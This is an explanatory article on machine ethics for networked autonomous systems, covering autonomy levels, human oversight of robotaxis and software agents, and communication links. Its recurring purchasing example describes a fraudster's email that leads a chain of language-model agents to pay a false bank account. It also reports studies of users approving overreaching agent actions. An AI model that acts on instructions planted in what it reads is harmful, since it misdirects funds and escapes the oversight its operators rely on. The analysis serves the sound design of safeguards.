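# Machine ethics for networked autonomous systems: how autonomy and communication links change what must be decided

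## What machine ethics is, and why it has mostly studied one machine at a time

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically. It lies between computer science and moral philosophy, and is also called machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics. The machine may be a robot, a vehicle or a program. Typical questions are which of two patients a care robot should attend to first, or how hard a driverless train should brake when sudden braking will throw standing passengers to the floor. Networked autonomous systems are groups of machines that do some of their work without a human decision and exchange messages with people, one another or shared infrastructure such as traffic signals. The right action for one machine in such a group depends on what the others do and on whether the messages it has received are true and recent.

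Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguish machine ethics, which covers what computers do, from computer ethics, which covers what people do with them. For example, whether a hospital ought to buy a robot that films its patients is a question about use. Machine ethics covers whether the robot should give the film to a nurse when the patient has objected, since somebody has to build the robot to do one or the other. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, draws the same distinction by treating machines as objects in the ethics of use and as subjects in machine ethics.

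Allen and colleagues argue that product safety, the engineering discipline for preventing harm, is not enough because no single person may understand a modern system as a whole. Hundreds of engineers, often in different companies, contribute components, and they commonly cannot predict what the assembled system will do in a new situation. Designers cannot decide in advance how a machine should respond to situations they cannot foresee, so the machine needs some way of assessing its own options. They give an everyday example in which Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card. When he then tried to buy fuel with it, the card company's central computer classed the purchase as suspicious and flagged his account. A person at the company listened to his explanation over the telephone and removed the flag. The consequences were minor, but they would be serious if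 an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving operation.

### Kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), gives the classification that most later writers start from. An ethical-impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anybody intended them. His example is the robotic camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features. A cash machine, for example, checks the balance, pays out the right amount and often caps the daily withdrawal, but its program contains no representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to particular cases and can reach a reasonable decision when those principles conflict. Moor had to take his example of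 this kind from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent makes the same kind of judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

Moor recommends the explicit agent as the field's target because he thinks full agents may never exist and implicit ones are too low an aim. Some modest explicit agents already exist. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a medical adviser that Anderson and colleagues built in 2006, which derived general rules from training cases. If a patient refused an antibiotic that might save their life, the program advised the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, and gave its reasoning. The nurse could ignore the advice, and the developers never tested the program with users in a real ward.

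Moor's four kinds help describe a single machine, though Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, criticize him for never defining an agent, which leaves it open to argument whether even an autopilot qualifies. His categories also describe each machine in a network but not what the machines cause together. A line of cars may consist entirely of implicit ethical agents, each with a sound safety design, and still end in a pile-up.

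Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in their book *Moral Machines* (2009), use two axes instead: how autonomous a system is, and how sensitive it is to moral considerations. The magazine Yale Scientific reports Wallach's own illustrations. A hammer has neither autonomy nor sensitivity. A thermostat has a little of both, since it responds to temperature and can turn on a furnace. (Temperature is hardly a moral consideration, so at this end of the scale "sensitivity" means only the range of inputs on which a device can act.)

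The axes suit networked machines better than Moor's kinds do, because a machine's position on them can change while it is running. Suppose a car receives a radio warning that an ambulance is approaching from behind a building. The message makes the car sensitive to something its cameras could not detect. If the connection fails, the car loses that sensitivity. If the same connection also carried a human's instructions, the car becomes more autonomous at the same moment, and must make more decisions with less information.

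Wallach and Allen treat independence from direct human oversight as the crucial part of autonomy. A review of *Moral Machines* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this emphasis draws attention away from designs in which the machine need not be autonomous. A lift is a kind of robot train, but it poses no trolley problems because its enclosed shaft keeps people off the track. In other cases, a human can intervene. The objection matters a good deal for systems with remote staff, where a good connection between the human and the machine may do more for safety than any moral reasoning inside the machine.

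### Whether the idea is coherent

Müller doubts that "machine ethics" has a consistent meaning. On a weak reading, a machine can "have an ethics" without reflecting, perhaps without even acting, which is less than people would normally require. On a strong reading, a machine with an ethics is a moral agent with its own responsibilities, and there may be no such machines at present. He also suspects that some of the discussion rests on the poor inference that there must be an ethics for machines because machines act in ethically relevant ways.

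One reply is to accept the weak reading and claim nothing more. Allen and colleagues set out to get artificial agents to act *as if* they were moral agents. They disagree about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but agree that the work can go ahead regardless. Wallach (2010), reading aloud from *Moral Machines*, says that an artificial moral agent might succeed even though nobody could ever hold it responsible, just as chess programs win tournaments but never get the credit.

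This reply is good enough for someone writing a specification, because a rule against overtaking a stopped school bus constrains a car whether or not the car understands it. But if the machine cannot bear responsibility, people have to. Müller points out that they already divide it, with the maker answering for the car's technical safety, the mechanic for its maintenance, and the public authorities for the road. Each machine that joins a network may add another maker and another operator to that division.

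### The habit of the single decider

The best-known problem in the field has one decision-maker. Allen and colleagues open with a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. They then replace the driver with a computer and suggest that such dilemmas will become likelier as driverless rail networks grow more complex. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes how machine learning researchers use dilemmas like this one as benchmarks for the ethical performance of algorithms, as when an autonomous vehicle "chooses" between two undesirable outcomes. In the basic case, everything except the decision-maker's choice is fixed. No second trolley has a computer choosing its own response, and nobody sends the driver a report that might be false.

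Surveys of working systems also suggest a focus on single machines, with some qualifications. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up the authors they found, and selected 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They classified each machine by its ethical theory and by its builders' technical and non-technical choices. They left out autonomy, partly to keep the classification simple and partly because builders rarely discuss it. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know how much of a decision a machine makes before a human or another machine can influence it. The survey is only indirect evidence of a focus on single machines, because its unit of analysis is the individual "ethical machine" and its selection rules exclude simulations of how ethics might emerge among artificial agents, which would have excluded some research on groups.

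Nallur describes in more detail how the implementations work and how their builders check them. Many builders give the program a dilemma and count the implementation a success if the program resolves it in a particular way. In one of his examples, Vanderelst and Winfield built Asimov's three laws into a small humanoid robot. Every few seconds, a "consequence engine" predicts the results of the robot's planned action. If it predicts a breach of a law, it gives the breach a large negative score, the largest for harm to a human, then interrupts the plan and sets new goals. The robot takes account of other entities in its surroundings, but Nallur describes no exchange of messages with them. This is a single-agent framework because it evaluates the options of one machine and treats everything else as part of the environment.

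Nallur also records significant exceptions. He lists the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gets a result that depends on what both choose, among the dilemmas that implementers have used. He also says that computer scientists in this area focus primarily on techniques for regulating how agents behave towards one another through norms, which are rules that apply to every agent in a system. But experiments have shown that it is hard to get several autonomous agents to agree on a single norm, and which norm should prevail when agents differ is still an open question. Most of the ethical implementations he then describes are contained within a single machine.

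Machine ethics has mostly studied one machine at a time partly because doing so is convenient. A dilemma with one chooser is easy to pose and score, whereas the alternative, in Nallur's account, is slow and expensive experiment. Responsibility is also easier to judge for an ordinary robot than for a large distributed system, as the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks. Yet the field's own examples often involve more than one machine. To show why the world needs artificial moral agents, Wallach and Allen chose the American power blackout of 2003, in which software agents and control systems at power plants started shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to intervene. The example of Allen's credit card also involved a petrol pump, a distant computer and a person on the telephone.

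Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues (2022) note in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* that publications on the ethics of autonomous systems have mostly taken the perspective of a single agent. Yet these systems have different levels of autonomy and complex communication infrastructures, which allow them to make decisions collectively. Frasheri and colleagues offer a framework for groups, called Caesar. In their view, the ethical issues of a single machine remain, and negotiation among several machines makes it harder both to reach an ethical decision and to establish who is accountable for it. They leave open whether networks also produce entirely new ethical issues.

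Two of their observations count against simply repeating the single-machine analysis for every machine in a network. First, a machine with fixed and well-understood limits can still do harm if a malicious agent sends it misleading information. Second, an earlier scheme that assigned accountability according to a system's level of automation does not cover machines that change their level as they interact, so nobody can determine in advance who will be accountable at a given time. A third consideration is joint action, the combined actions of several machines judged as one, which may injure someone even if each machine's contribution is defensible by itself.

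### Three cases

Three self-driving cars travel in one lane and send each other short radio messages about their speed and braking. A child runs into the road and the leading car brakes. The middle car cannot work out how hard to brake from its own position alone, because it will hit the car in front if it brakes too gently, and the rear car may hit it if it brakes too hard. Latency, the time from when a message is sent until the receiver can use it, reduces the room for error. At 90 kilometres an hour a car covers 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second. If two cars start ten metres apart and brake equally hard, but the follower responds a tenth of a second late, the gap shrinks by a quarter.

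A robotaxi fleet adds people to the network. Its cars carry passengers with no driver on board, and control-room staff each watch several cars and help when one gets stuck, for example by approving a route around roadworks. These staff are supervisors, humans who watch, approve or correct a machine over a link. A link is any channel that carries messages between a machine and a human, another machine or shared infrastructure. Suppose a car halts across a junction as an ambulance approaches, and the mobile connection drops. The designers need to have decided beforehand what the car does then, which is its fallback, and whether it may refuse an instruction that conflicts with its own sensors. Earlier still, the fleet's operator makes an ethically weighty choice when it decides how many cars one supervisor should watch.

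Software alone can form a network of this kind. A language-model agent is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that plans and acts through software tools. Suppose a company hands its purchasing to three such agents. One reads suppliers' emails, another compares offers, and the third makes payments. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails new bank details. The reading agent summarises the claim as a fact, the comparing agent passes the summary along, and the paying agent sends the money. Each has done the task its designers gave it. The agents communicate in ordinary language, so an observation, a guess and an order can look much the same, and the agent that acts on a message may receive no indication of where it came from.

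Anyone specifying or reviewing such a system should first establish each machine's autonomy, meaning how much of each function, from sensing to acting, it performs without a human decision. They should examine the links next, because a late or false message has an effect only through what the receiving machine does with it. They can then derive the ethical questions from the autonomy and the links together. Some of these questions belong with a human, so the next step is to define the supervisor's role and the fallback for a lost link. The questions left to the machines require an ethical framework that can handle joint action, faulty messages, changes of autonomy and the need to trace responsibility. The specifier then assigns responsibility to particular people and organisations, and finally tests whether the system behaves as specified, including when a link fails.

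## Establishing how much autonomy the system has

A machine can have a great deal of autonomy in one function and almost none in another, so a rating has to start by separating its functions. The usual way of doing this comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree.

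They grade the degree of autonomy on a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. At step 1 the human does everything. At step 5 the computer carries out its suggested action if the human approves, and at step 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action. At step 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards. At step 10 it decides and acts without regard to the human. The scale suits choosing and acting better than sensing, for which it is usually enough to record who collects the information and who sees it.

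The table applies the four functions to the robotaxi and to the purchasing team of language-model agents. The robotaxi appears twice because its autonomy changes during a single trip.

| Function | Robotaxi in ordinary traffic | Robotaxi stuck at roadworks | Purchasing team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Car's sensors | Car's sensors, with a supervisor watching the video | Reading agent opens suppliers' emails |
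| Analysing it | Car | Car works out possible routes; supervisor judges whether they are safe | Reading agent summarises; comparing agent ranks the offers |
| Choosing an action | Car | Supervisor approves or rejects a route | Comparing agent |
| Carrying it out | Car | Car | Paying agent |

At the roadworks, the robotaxi drops from about step 7 to step 5 in choosing an action but still steers and brakes for itself. A single number for the whole car would not show this change, or where in the process the human comes in, which can matter more. Suppose the company adds a clerk to the purchasing team to approve every payment. The clerk sees only a summary in which the reading agent has already presented the fraudster's claim as fact, so the team is less well supervised than it looks. The error happened in the analysis, which is as automated as before. To give the clerk a real choice, the company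 would have to show them the original email and have somebody telephone the supplier.

A rating of this kind records how tasks are divided between people and the system, but it is a poor basis for predicting how well people will do theirs. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague Kaber that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

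### Two scales for whole systems

Single levels persist partly because regulators and companies can attach rules to them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites the driving levels of SAE International, the car industry's standards body, as an example. SAE published them in 2014 and based them on how much attention a driver must pay. *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics* (Narayanan, 2023) summarises the levels. At level 0 the driver does everything. The car supports either steering or speed at level 1 and both at level 2, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the car also watches the road, but the driver must be ready to take back control. At level 4 the car keeps control even if the driver doesn't respond to a request to intervene. At level 5 it completes the whole journey without a driver.

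Up to level 2, the driver makes the morally relevant choices, such as whether to brake for a dog with a lorry close behind. At level 3, the car makes them until it asks the driver to take over, and the later the request comes, the less choice the driver has left. From level 4 upwards, the car's design cannot rely on anyone intervening.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades software agents by the role left to the user. It illustrates the levels with one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and one agent. The agent's model and tools stay the same across levels, and only the developer's decisions about when to involve the user change. Who makes the moral choices at each level follows fairly directly from the controls the paper describes, though it does not discuss that question.

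| Level and user's role | What the agent does | Who makes the morally relevant choices | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Helps on request | User, during the work | Directs the work and approves actions |
| L2, collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Whichever of the two is doing that part | Edits the agent's work or takes it over |
| L3, consultant | Does most of the work and asks for advice | Agent, guided by the user's preferences | Pauses the agent and requests changes |
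| L4, approver | Works alone until it is blocked or meets a consequential action | Agent, except where it must ask | Approves or rejects, and may set conditions beforehand |
| L5, observer | Does everything | Agent during the work, or its developers beforehand | Emergency off-switch only |

At L4, the human acts as an approver. Unless somebody has listed the actions that need approval, the agent has to recognise which ones are consequential, so it also decides when a human ought to decide. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that recognising these actions may be difficult.

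### Rating the robotaxi and the purchasing team

Level 4 is the best SAE rating for the robotaxi, though the level is hard to judge because there is no driver to measure against. The car is at least level 4 because it stays in control whether or not a human responds, if only by stopping safely. It falls short of level 5 because it cannot complete every journey alone. At roadworks, it waits until somebody in a control room answers. The fleet's operator might still claim level 5 on the grounds that the car has no driver and the supervisor who approves a route never touches the steering. A reviewer who saw "level 5" on the form would then have no reason to ask about the control room.

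On Feng and colleagues' scale, the rating depends on who counts as the user. They define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which for a taxi means the passenger. After naming a destination, the passenger can do little except watch and perhaps press a stop button, so the car is at L5 for the passenger. For the supervisor, it is at L4 when it needs a route approved and at L3 when it requests an opinion on what is blocking the road. A specification should name the person each rating applies to.

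For the purchasing team, the nearest equivalent to the driving levels is Narayanan's adaptation of them to robots. At level 4 a human is present but not necessarily in control of every situation, and at level 5 a human has no part in any task. The fraud case is level 5 because nobody looks at the email or the payment before the money goes. It is also L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale if the company's staff are the user. The rating can differ between the agents, because that scale allows the user to be another agent. If the paying agent asks the comparing agent to confirm an unusual transfer, it is working at L4, where the user is an approver. An auditor could wrongly take that to mean a person approved the transfer.

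Liu and colleagues turn these levels into tiers of risk: low for L1 and L2, medium for L3 and L4, and high for L5. A system of several agents takes the tier of its riskiest member, so two harmless agents can't lower the rating of a dangerous one. Their method also scores twelve dimensions of risk, and a single high score puts an agent in the top tier. Full authority to execute transactions earns a high score, so the paying agent would be in the top tier even if a manager approved every transfer. This seems right because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an L4 agent that needs only a simple approval to generate revenue carries risks similar to those of an L5 agent that does it alone.

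At the top of both scales, where no human chooses at the moment of action, the designers may have settled the choice months earlier, or the machine may make it on the spot. *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018) uses Wallach and Allen's terms for this difference. A machine has operational morality if its designers have entirely settled the moral significance of its actions, and functional morality if it makes moral judgements itself. Dennis and Slavkovik think it clearly better to settle the choices in design, since people can then evaluate them and give assurances about what the machine will do. They accept moral reasoning in operation only where the setting is too complex or unpredictable for any other option. For example, a designer can easily forbid a robotaxi to stop across the exit of a fire station, but would find it harder to decide in advance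 whether the car should mount a pavement to let an ambulance pass.

### Narayanan's levels 6 and 7

Narayanan observes that the existing levels leave out a sense of right and wrong, and proposes two more. A level 6 machine is fully automated and has a moral sense of when to act independently of humans. It hands control back to them when it is morally undecided. A level 7 machine judges whether its actions are right or wrong without human intervention. His reason is that a fixed command is useless in a dilemma. For example, a car ordered never to hit a cyclist has no way to decide what to do when the only alternative is to swerve into a mother and child.

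Level 6 sits awkwardly above level 5 because it brings back a human whom level 5 had removed. That person has to be reachable, informed and quick. A robotaxi stuck at roadworks or a payment to a new bank account can wait for an answer, but with the braking cars, the time to choose would run out before a supervisor understood the question. The machine must also detect that it is undecided. In the fraud, the paying agent receives an ordinary-looking fact about a supplier's bank details, with nothing in it to prompt a moral doubt.

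Narayanan also uses fatal crashes involving partly automated cars to argue for machines with a moral sense, but this evidence is weaker. In May 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a tractor-trailer in Williston, Florida, after its system failed to distinguish the trailer's white side from a bright sky. Narayanan himself says that a machine cannot decide about something it has not sensed, so moral judgement would have made no difference in this crash, though a radio message from the tractor-trailer might have.

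### Whether more autonomy calls for more ethical capacity

The two extra levels reflect a wider idea that a machine's ethical capacity should rise with its autonomy. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü, in *Robots*, argue that machine morality must come in degrees, according to the machine's agency, autonomy and intelligence. A program that trades stocks or cars needs the norms of its field, so that it does not cheat people to increase someone else's profit. A highly autonomous robot with a significant impact on people needs more advanced ethical abilities. They insist that this does not relieve designers, manufacturers and users of their own responsibilities.

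Autonomy alone is the wrong measure of the ethical capacity a machine needs, though the argument for it is appealing because something has to make the choices that people give up. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which a narrow set of tools restricts. They describe an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator. It is highly autonomous and has almost no ethical choices to make. An agent that makes payments and consults a manager before each transfer has less autonomy but can do far more damage. The ethical capacity a machine needs depends on the consequential choices that people leave to it, and these depend on its tools and communication links as well as its level of autonomy.

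*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, argues instead for limiting autonomy itself. Both positions could be true, since a fully autonomous machine might need great ethical capacity and still be something nobody should build. They disagree over whether any amount of ethical capacity would make full autonomy acceptable.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) accepts that formal proofs, or models of different origins, can replace part of the checking that people do. But he reserves for humans the authority over the specification that every automatic check relies on, the accountability that current rules do not let them delegate, and the power to halt the system as a last resort. This gives some reason to think that, at least in software security, better moral reasoning in the machine would not remove the need for any of these human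 roles. Similarly, an automated purchasing agent with perfect judgement would still lack the standing to decide which suppliers a company is willing to deal with.

Ghanem also reports some evidence on the other side. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems working under a rule that barred human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also found eighteen previously unknown flaws in real software. Feng and colleagues think L5 may be justifiable in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

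A flat prohibition on full autonomy works badly when applied to individual functions. No human can approve a braking command in a tenth of a second, so banning full autonomy in braking would rule out the line of cars. The prohibition is much more persuasive for a whole system with open-ended goals and wide access. Ghanem's five criteria for setting autonomy are more useful to someone writing a specification: how serious the consequences are, whether they can be reversed, how urgent the action is, whether it can be verified, and how exposed it is to an adversary. Braking is irreversible and dangerous, but it is also extremely urgent. A change of bank details is hard to reverse and attractive to criminals, but it can wait a few hours, so the company has little reason to leave it to the agents.

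### From designed autonomy to autonomy in use

The ratings so far describe designed autonomy, which is what the developers built the machine to do without a human decision. One way to assess it is to read the code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) scores the program that runs an agent for its impact and for the oversight it provides, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent. Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how agent and user interact. They propose an assisted evaluation, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. A person then gives more help in each round until the agent reaches a required score. The least help it needs to reach that score determines its autonomy level.

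This test is also flawed because it partly measures competence, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A weak agent that acts without ever consulting anyone would still get a low autonomy rating, because it would need a lot of help to pass.

Designed autonomy is also less fixed than one might assume from a certificate. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as a setting in the software around the model, which an operator can adjust for each task, tool and company policy. The agent may wait for approval before acting, submit its results for review afterwards, or run freely until a warning sign makes it stop and ask. Review afterwards is fine for a draft report, which can still be corrected, but nearly useless for a bank transfer, because the money has already been sent.

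*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that autonomy varied considerably within single products. On six business platforms, customers set the triggers and limits by hand, and the finished agent then responded to events such as a new email with no human involved in the task. Someone who rated such a platform only during set-up would miss this later autonomy. With five of the 30 agents, users could not easily intervene between sending a request and receiving the result. The survey also found five agents with a "watch mode" for following critical actions live.

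The most detailed figures on use come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its programming agent, Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action by hand, according to the company's text as republished in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the study on the site jc-aiwiki puts the share above 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, and reports that the rate of interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may therefore have moved from approving actions to watching the agent, which is still a form of supervision.

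Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a human nearly five hours. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) had reached only about 45 minutes by January 2026. But Anthropic concedes, in a passage quoted on Ftrain, that these figures measure different things. METR's figure measures the difficulty of a task in an idealised test, while the Claude Code figure measures how long the model runs in real work. Even if a machine can finish a task, people must still decide whether to leave the choices within it to the machine.

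### When approval becomes routine

Rating a system L4 means assuming that the approver sometimes refuses. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were shown permission prompts for overreaching actions. They approved 40.3% of 238 such prompts with a human in the loop, 46.1% of 308 in an automatic mode, and 66.8% of 199 where they had written their own permission policies. The comparison was exploratory, but approval was common in all three arrangements. Perhaps those who had written policies assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad requests.

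Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest more ordinary reasons. One participant often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Several skipped the reasoning that agents display because it was too long or took too much attention. Participants looked harder when a task seemed risky, but this helps only if the risk is visible. The amount of time people spend with agents probably matters too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. Some users also do not know what their role is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over.

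An approver can also be attentive and still miss the same errors as the machine. Ghanem gives the mathematics for a pair consisting of a maker and a checker. Let *b* be the probability that the maker introduces an error in a given situation, and *t* the probability that the checker misses it. The proportion of cases in which an error gets past both is

average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

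The covariance is positive when the two tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose one payment in ten is a hard case. In hard cases the agent errs half the time and the checker misses half of those errors, while in easy cases neither fails. Each fails 5% of the time on average, so a reviewer who assumed independence would expect one bad payment in 400, but the true figure is one in 40. Ghanem is mainly concerned about models that share training data or ancestry, which is a good reason not to count the comparing agent's confirmation as a safeguard. He adds that a person who reads the machine's output before forming a view is no longer independent of it either.

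Asking people to approve more actions is unlikely to help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that humans cannot approve each action in a long chain, and recommends that they make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers can relax these requirements once an agent has proved reliable, but the evidence has to come from similar actions. A thousand correct payments to familiar suppliers are poor evidence that an agent will correctly handle its first request to change an account number. *Automation*, a design standard from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, goes further and requires users to have an active role at every level of automation, on the grounds that nobody can stay aware of a system's state by watching passively.

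Even a correct autonomy rating can go out of date. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body confirms the highest level at which an agent may operate, but a new tool or environment can invalidate the result. In a networked system, the change may take only a second. An L4 robotaxi that loses its connection no longer has an approver and must either wait or decide for itself.

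## Describing the communication links

An autonomy rating is incomplete without a diagram of the system's communication links that shows who can send messages to whom and what can go wrong with those messages in transit.

### How to draw the links

The communication links can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for every machine, person and organisation that can affect the system by sending a message. These include shared infrastructure, such as traffic signals, and outsiders. The fraudster in the purchasing case is included because the reading agent opens whatever arrives. An arrow marks each direction in which messages can travel, since a car that receives an ambulance's warning may be unable to reply.

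The arrows representing the links will form a shape. Two parties may communicate one to one, or many machines may communicate through a centre, as robotaxis do through a control room. The centre can read every message, but if it fails, all the machines lose contact at once. Linking every machine to every other avoids dependence on a centre, but *n* machines then need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, or three for three cars and 4,950 for a hundred. In a chain, each machine passes messages to the next, and every step can add delay or error. If each of ten steps delivers 99% of messages, only about 90% reach the end. Among language-model agents, the shape can also affect how a mistake spreads.

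Each arrow needs five labels: what the messages contain, how fast they travel, how reliably they arrive, whether the receiver can verify the sender, and who else can read them. The table gives a first version of these labels for the three cases.

| | Vehicle-to-vehicle radio | Robotaxi and remote staff | Purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | All to all, within radio range | Through a centre | Chain, with outsiders at the start |
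| Content | Position, speed, braking warnings | Video and questions from the car; answers from staff | Summaries, rankings and payment orders in ordinary language |
| Speed | Fractions of a second, longer if early copies fail to arrive | Fractions of a second, plus the time a person takes to answer | Mostly the time each agent takes to process a message |
| Reliability | Some broadcasts never arrive | Varies with mobile coverage and can fail completely | Messages nearly always arrive, but an agent may change their meaning |
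| Can the receiver verify the sender? | Yes, if messages carry digital signatures | Yes, if the car checks that the sender is authorised | Agents can verify one another, but not the person behind an email |
| Who else can read it? | Anyone nearby with a receiver | The operator, its contractors and anyone with access to recordings | The company, its software suppliers and anyone with access to the logs |

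The speed label should include the slowest plausible delivery as well as the typical one, because a median doesn't show how slow the slower half of messages are. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) gives the American robotaxi company's median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. This delay hardly matters for a car waiting at roadworks, but a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, and the reply takes more time. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven American operators of self-driving vehicles, found that delays varied between companies, and concluded that each was deciding for itself how much delay was unsafe.

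Messages between software agents often pass through more machines than users expect. *Internet of Agents* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an architecture in which each agent registers with a proxy agent at a gateway, a computer that serves its domain. The gateways announce what their agents can do and relay messages between domains. If the purchasing team negotiated with a supplier's agent through this system, a conversation that looked one to one would pass through at least two other machines. Each could delay the messages and, unless the agents used encryption, read them. A gateway also ranks the agents available for a task, so whoever writes the ranking rules has some influence over which suppliers get business.

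Wang and colleagues want agents to be able to prove their identity across domains. Such proof establishes who sent a message, but not whether the message is true. In the fraud, the paying agent's instructions did come from the comparing agent, so an identity check would have passed.

### What a link changes morally

A link changes what a machine can know. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define knowledge without requiring awareness. A machine knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with the information available to it. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know the fact. Suppose the reading agent has the address that the fraudster's email came from, and the comparing agent has the supplier's real address on file. The team has distributed knowledge that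 the addresses don't match, but no single agent knows it. Passing the sender's address along with the summary would let the comparing agent know it too, so the company could hardly excuse the payment by claiming the information was unavailable.

Links also change what machines can do together. One car can pull over for an ambulance, but opening a lane takes a line of cars. Once the cars can coordinate, leaving the lane blocked becomes a failure that somebody might be responsible for. Coordination can also do harm, as when two shops' pricing agents keep their prices high together.

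Finally, links can give some parties authority over others. An arrow from a supervisor to a car might carry advice the car can reject or a command it must obey, and the drawing should show which. Waymo's safety chief told a Senate hearing that remote staff provide guidance while the vehicle remains in control of the driving, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*. But The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a US Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle. The drawing therefore needs at least two arrows from the control room to each car, with different levels of authority.

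### Why messages cannot produce complete certainty

Some joint actions are dangerous unless everyone takes part. Halpern and Moses analyse a standard example, the coordinated-attack problem. Two generals camp on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan to attack yet, and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. Suppose that every message happens to get through.

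General A sends the first message, "Let's attack at dawn." When it arrives, B knows the plan, but A does not know that B has received the message and so will not attack yet. B sends a second message to acknowledge the first. When it arrives, A knows that B knows the plan. But B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A would not attack without it, so B will not attack either. A sends a third message to acknowledge the second. When it arrives, B knows that A knows that B knows the plan, but A cannot tell whether it arrived.

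Each further message adds a level of knowledge but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived. The generals need common knowledge of the attack: both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that no finite exchange can produce this over a channel that may lose messages. Suppose some exchange were enough, and take the shortest one. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether that message arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the receiver must attack even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that this was the shortest exchange. An exchange of no messages cannot work either, because B would never have heard of the plan.

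When a link may lose messages, two machines cannot be guaranteed to act together if each must first be certain that the other will act. For example, two care robots connected by such a link may need to lift a patient from opposite ends of a bed. They will never lift if they can arrange the lift only over that link and each must be certain that the other will lift at the same moment.

Machines can make and keep promises even when messages may be lost. Suppose two robotaxis meet at a stretch of road with room for one, and the first sends the message "I will wait until you are through." It can keep this promise whether or not the message arrives. The second car enters only if it receives the message, so if the message is lost, both cars wait and are delayed but do not collide. This method works because only one car has to move.

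Designers can also settle some matters before the machines exchange any messages. Halpern and Moses point out that the meaning of a red light is common knowledge among licensed drivers because they belong to the same community. But the fact that a particular light is red may not be common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, a pedestrian crosses without noticing that the signal is against her and holds up motorists who have all seen it. Similarly, a maker can install a rule about which robotaxi waits, but the cars still need sensors or messages to find out which of them must wait.

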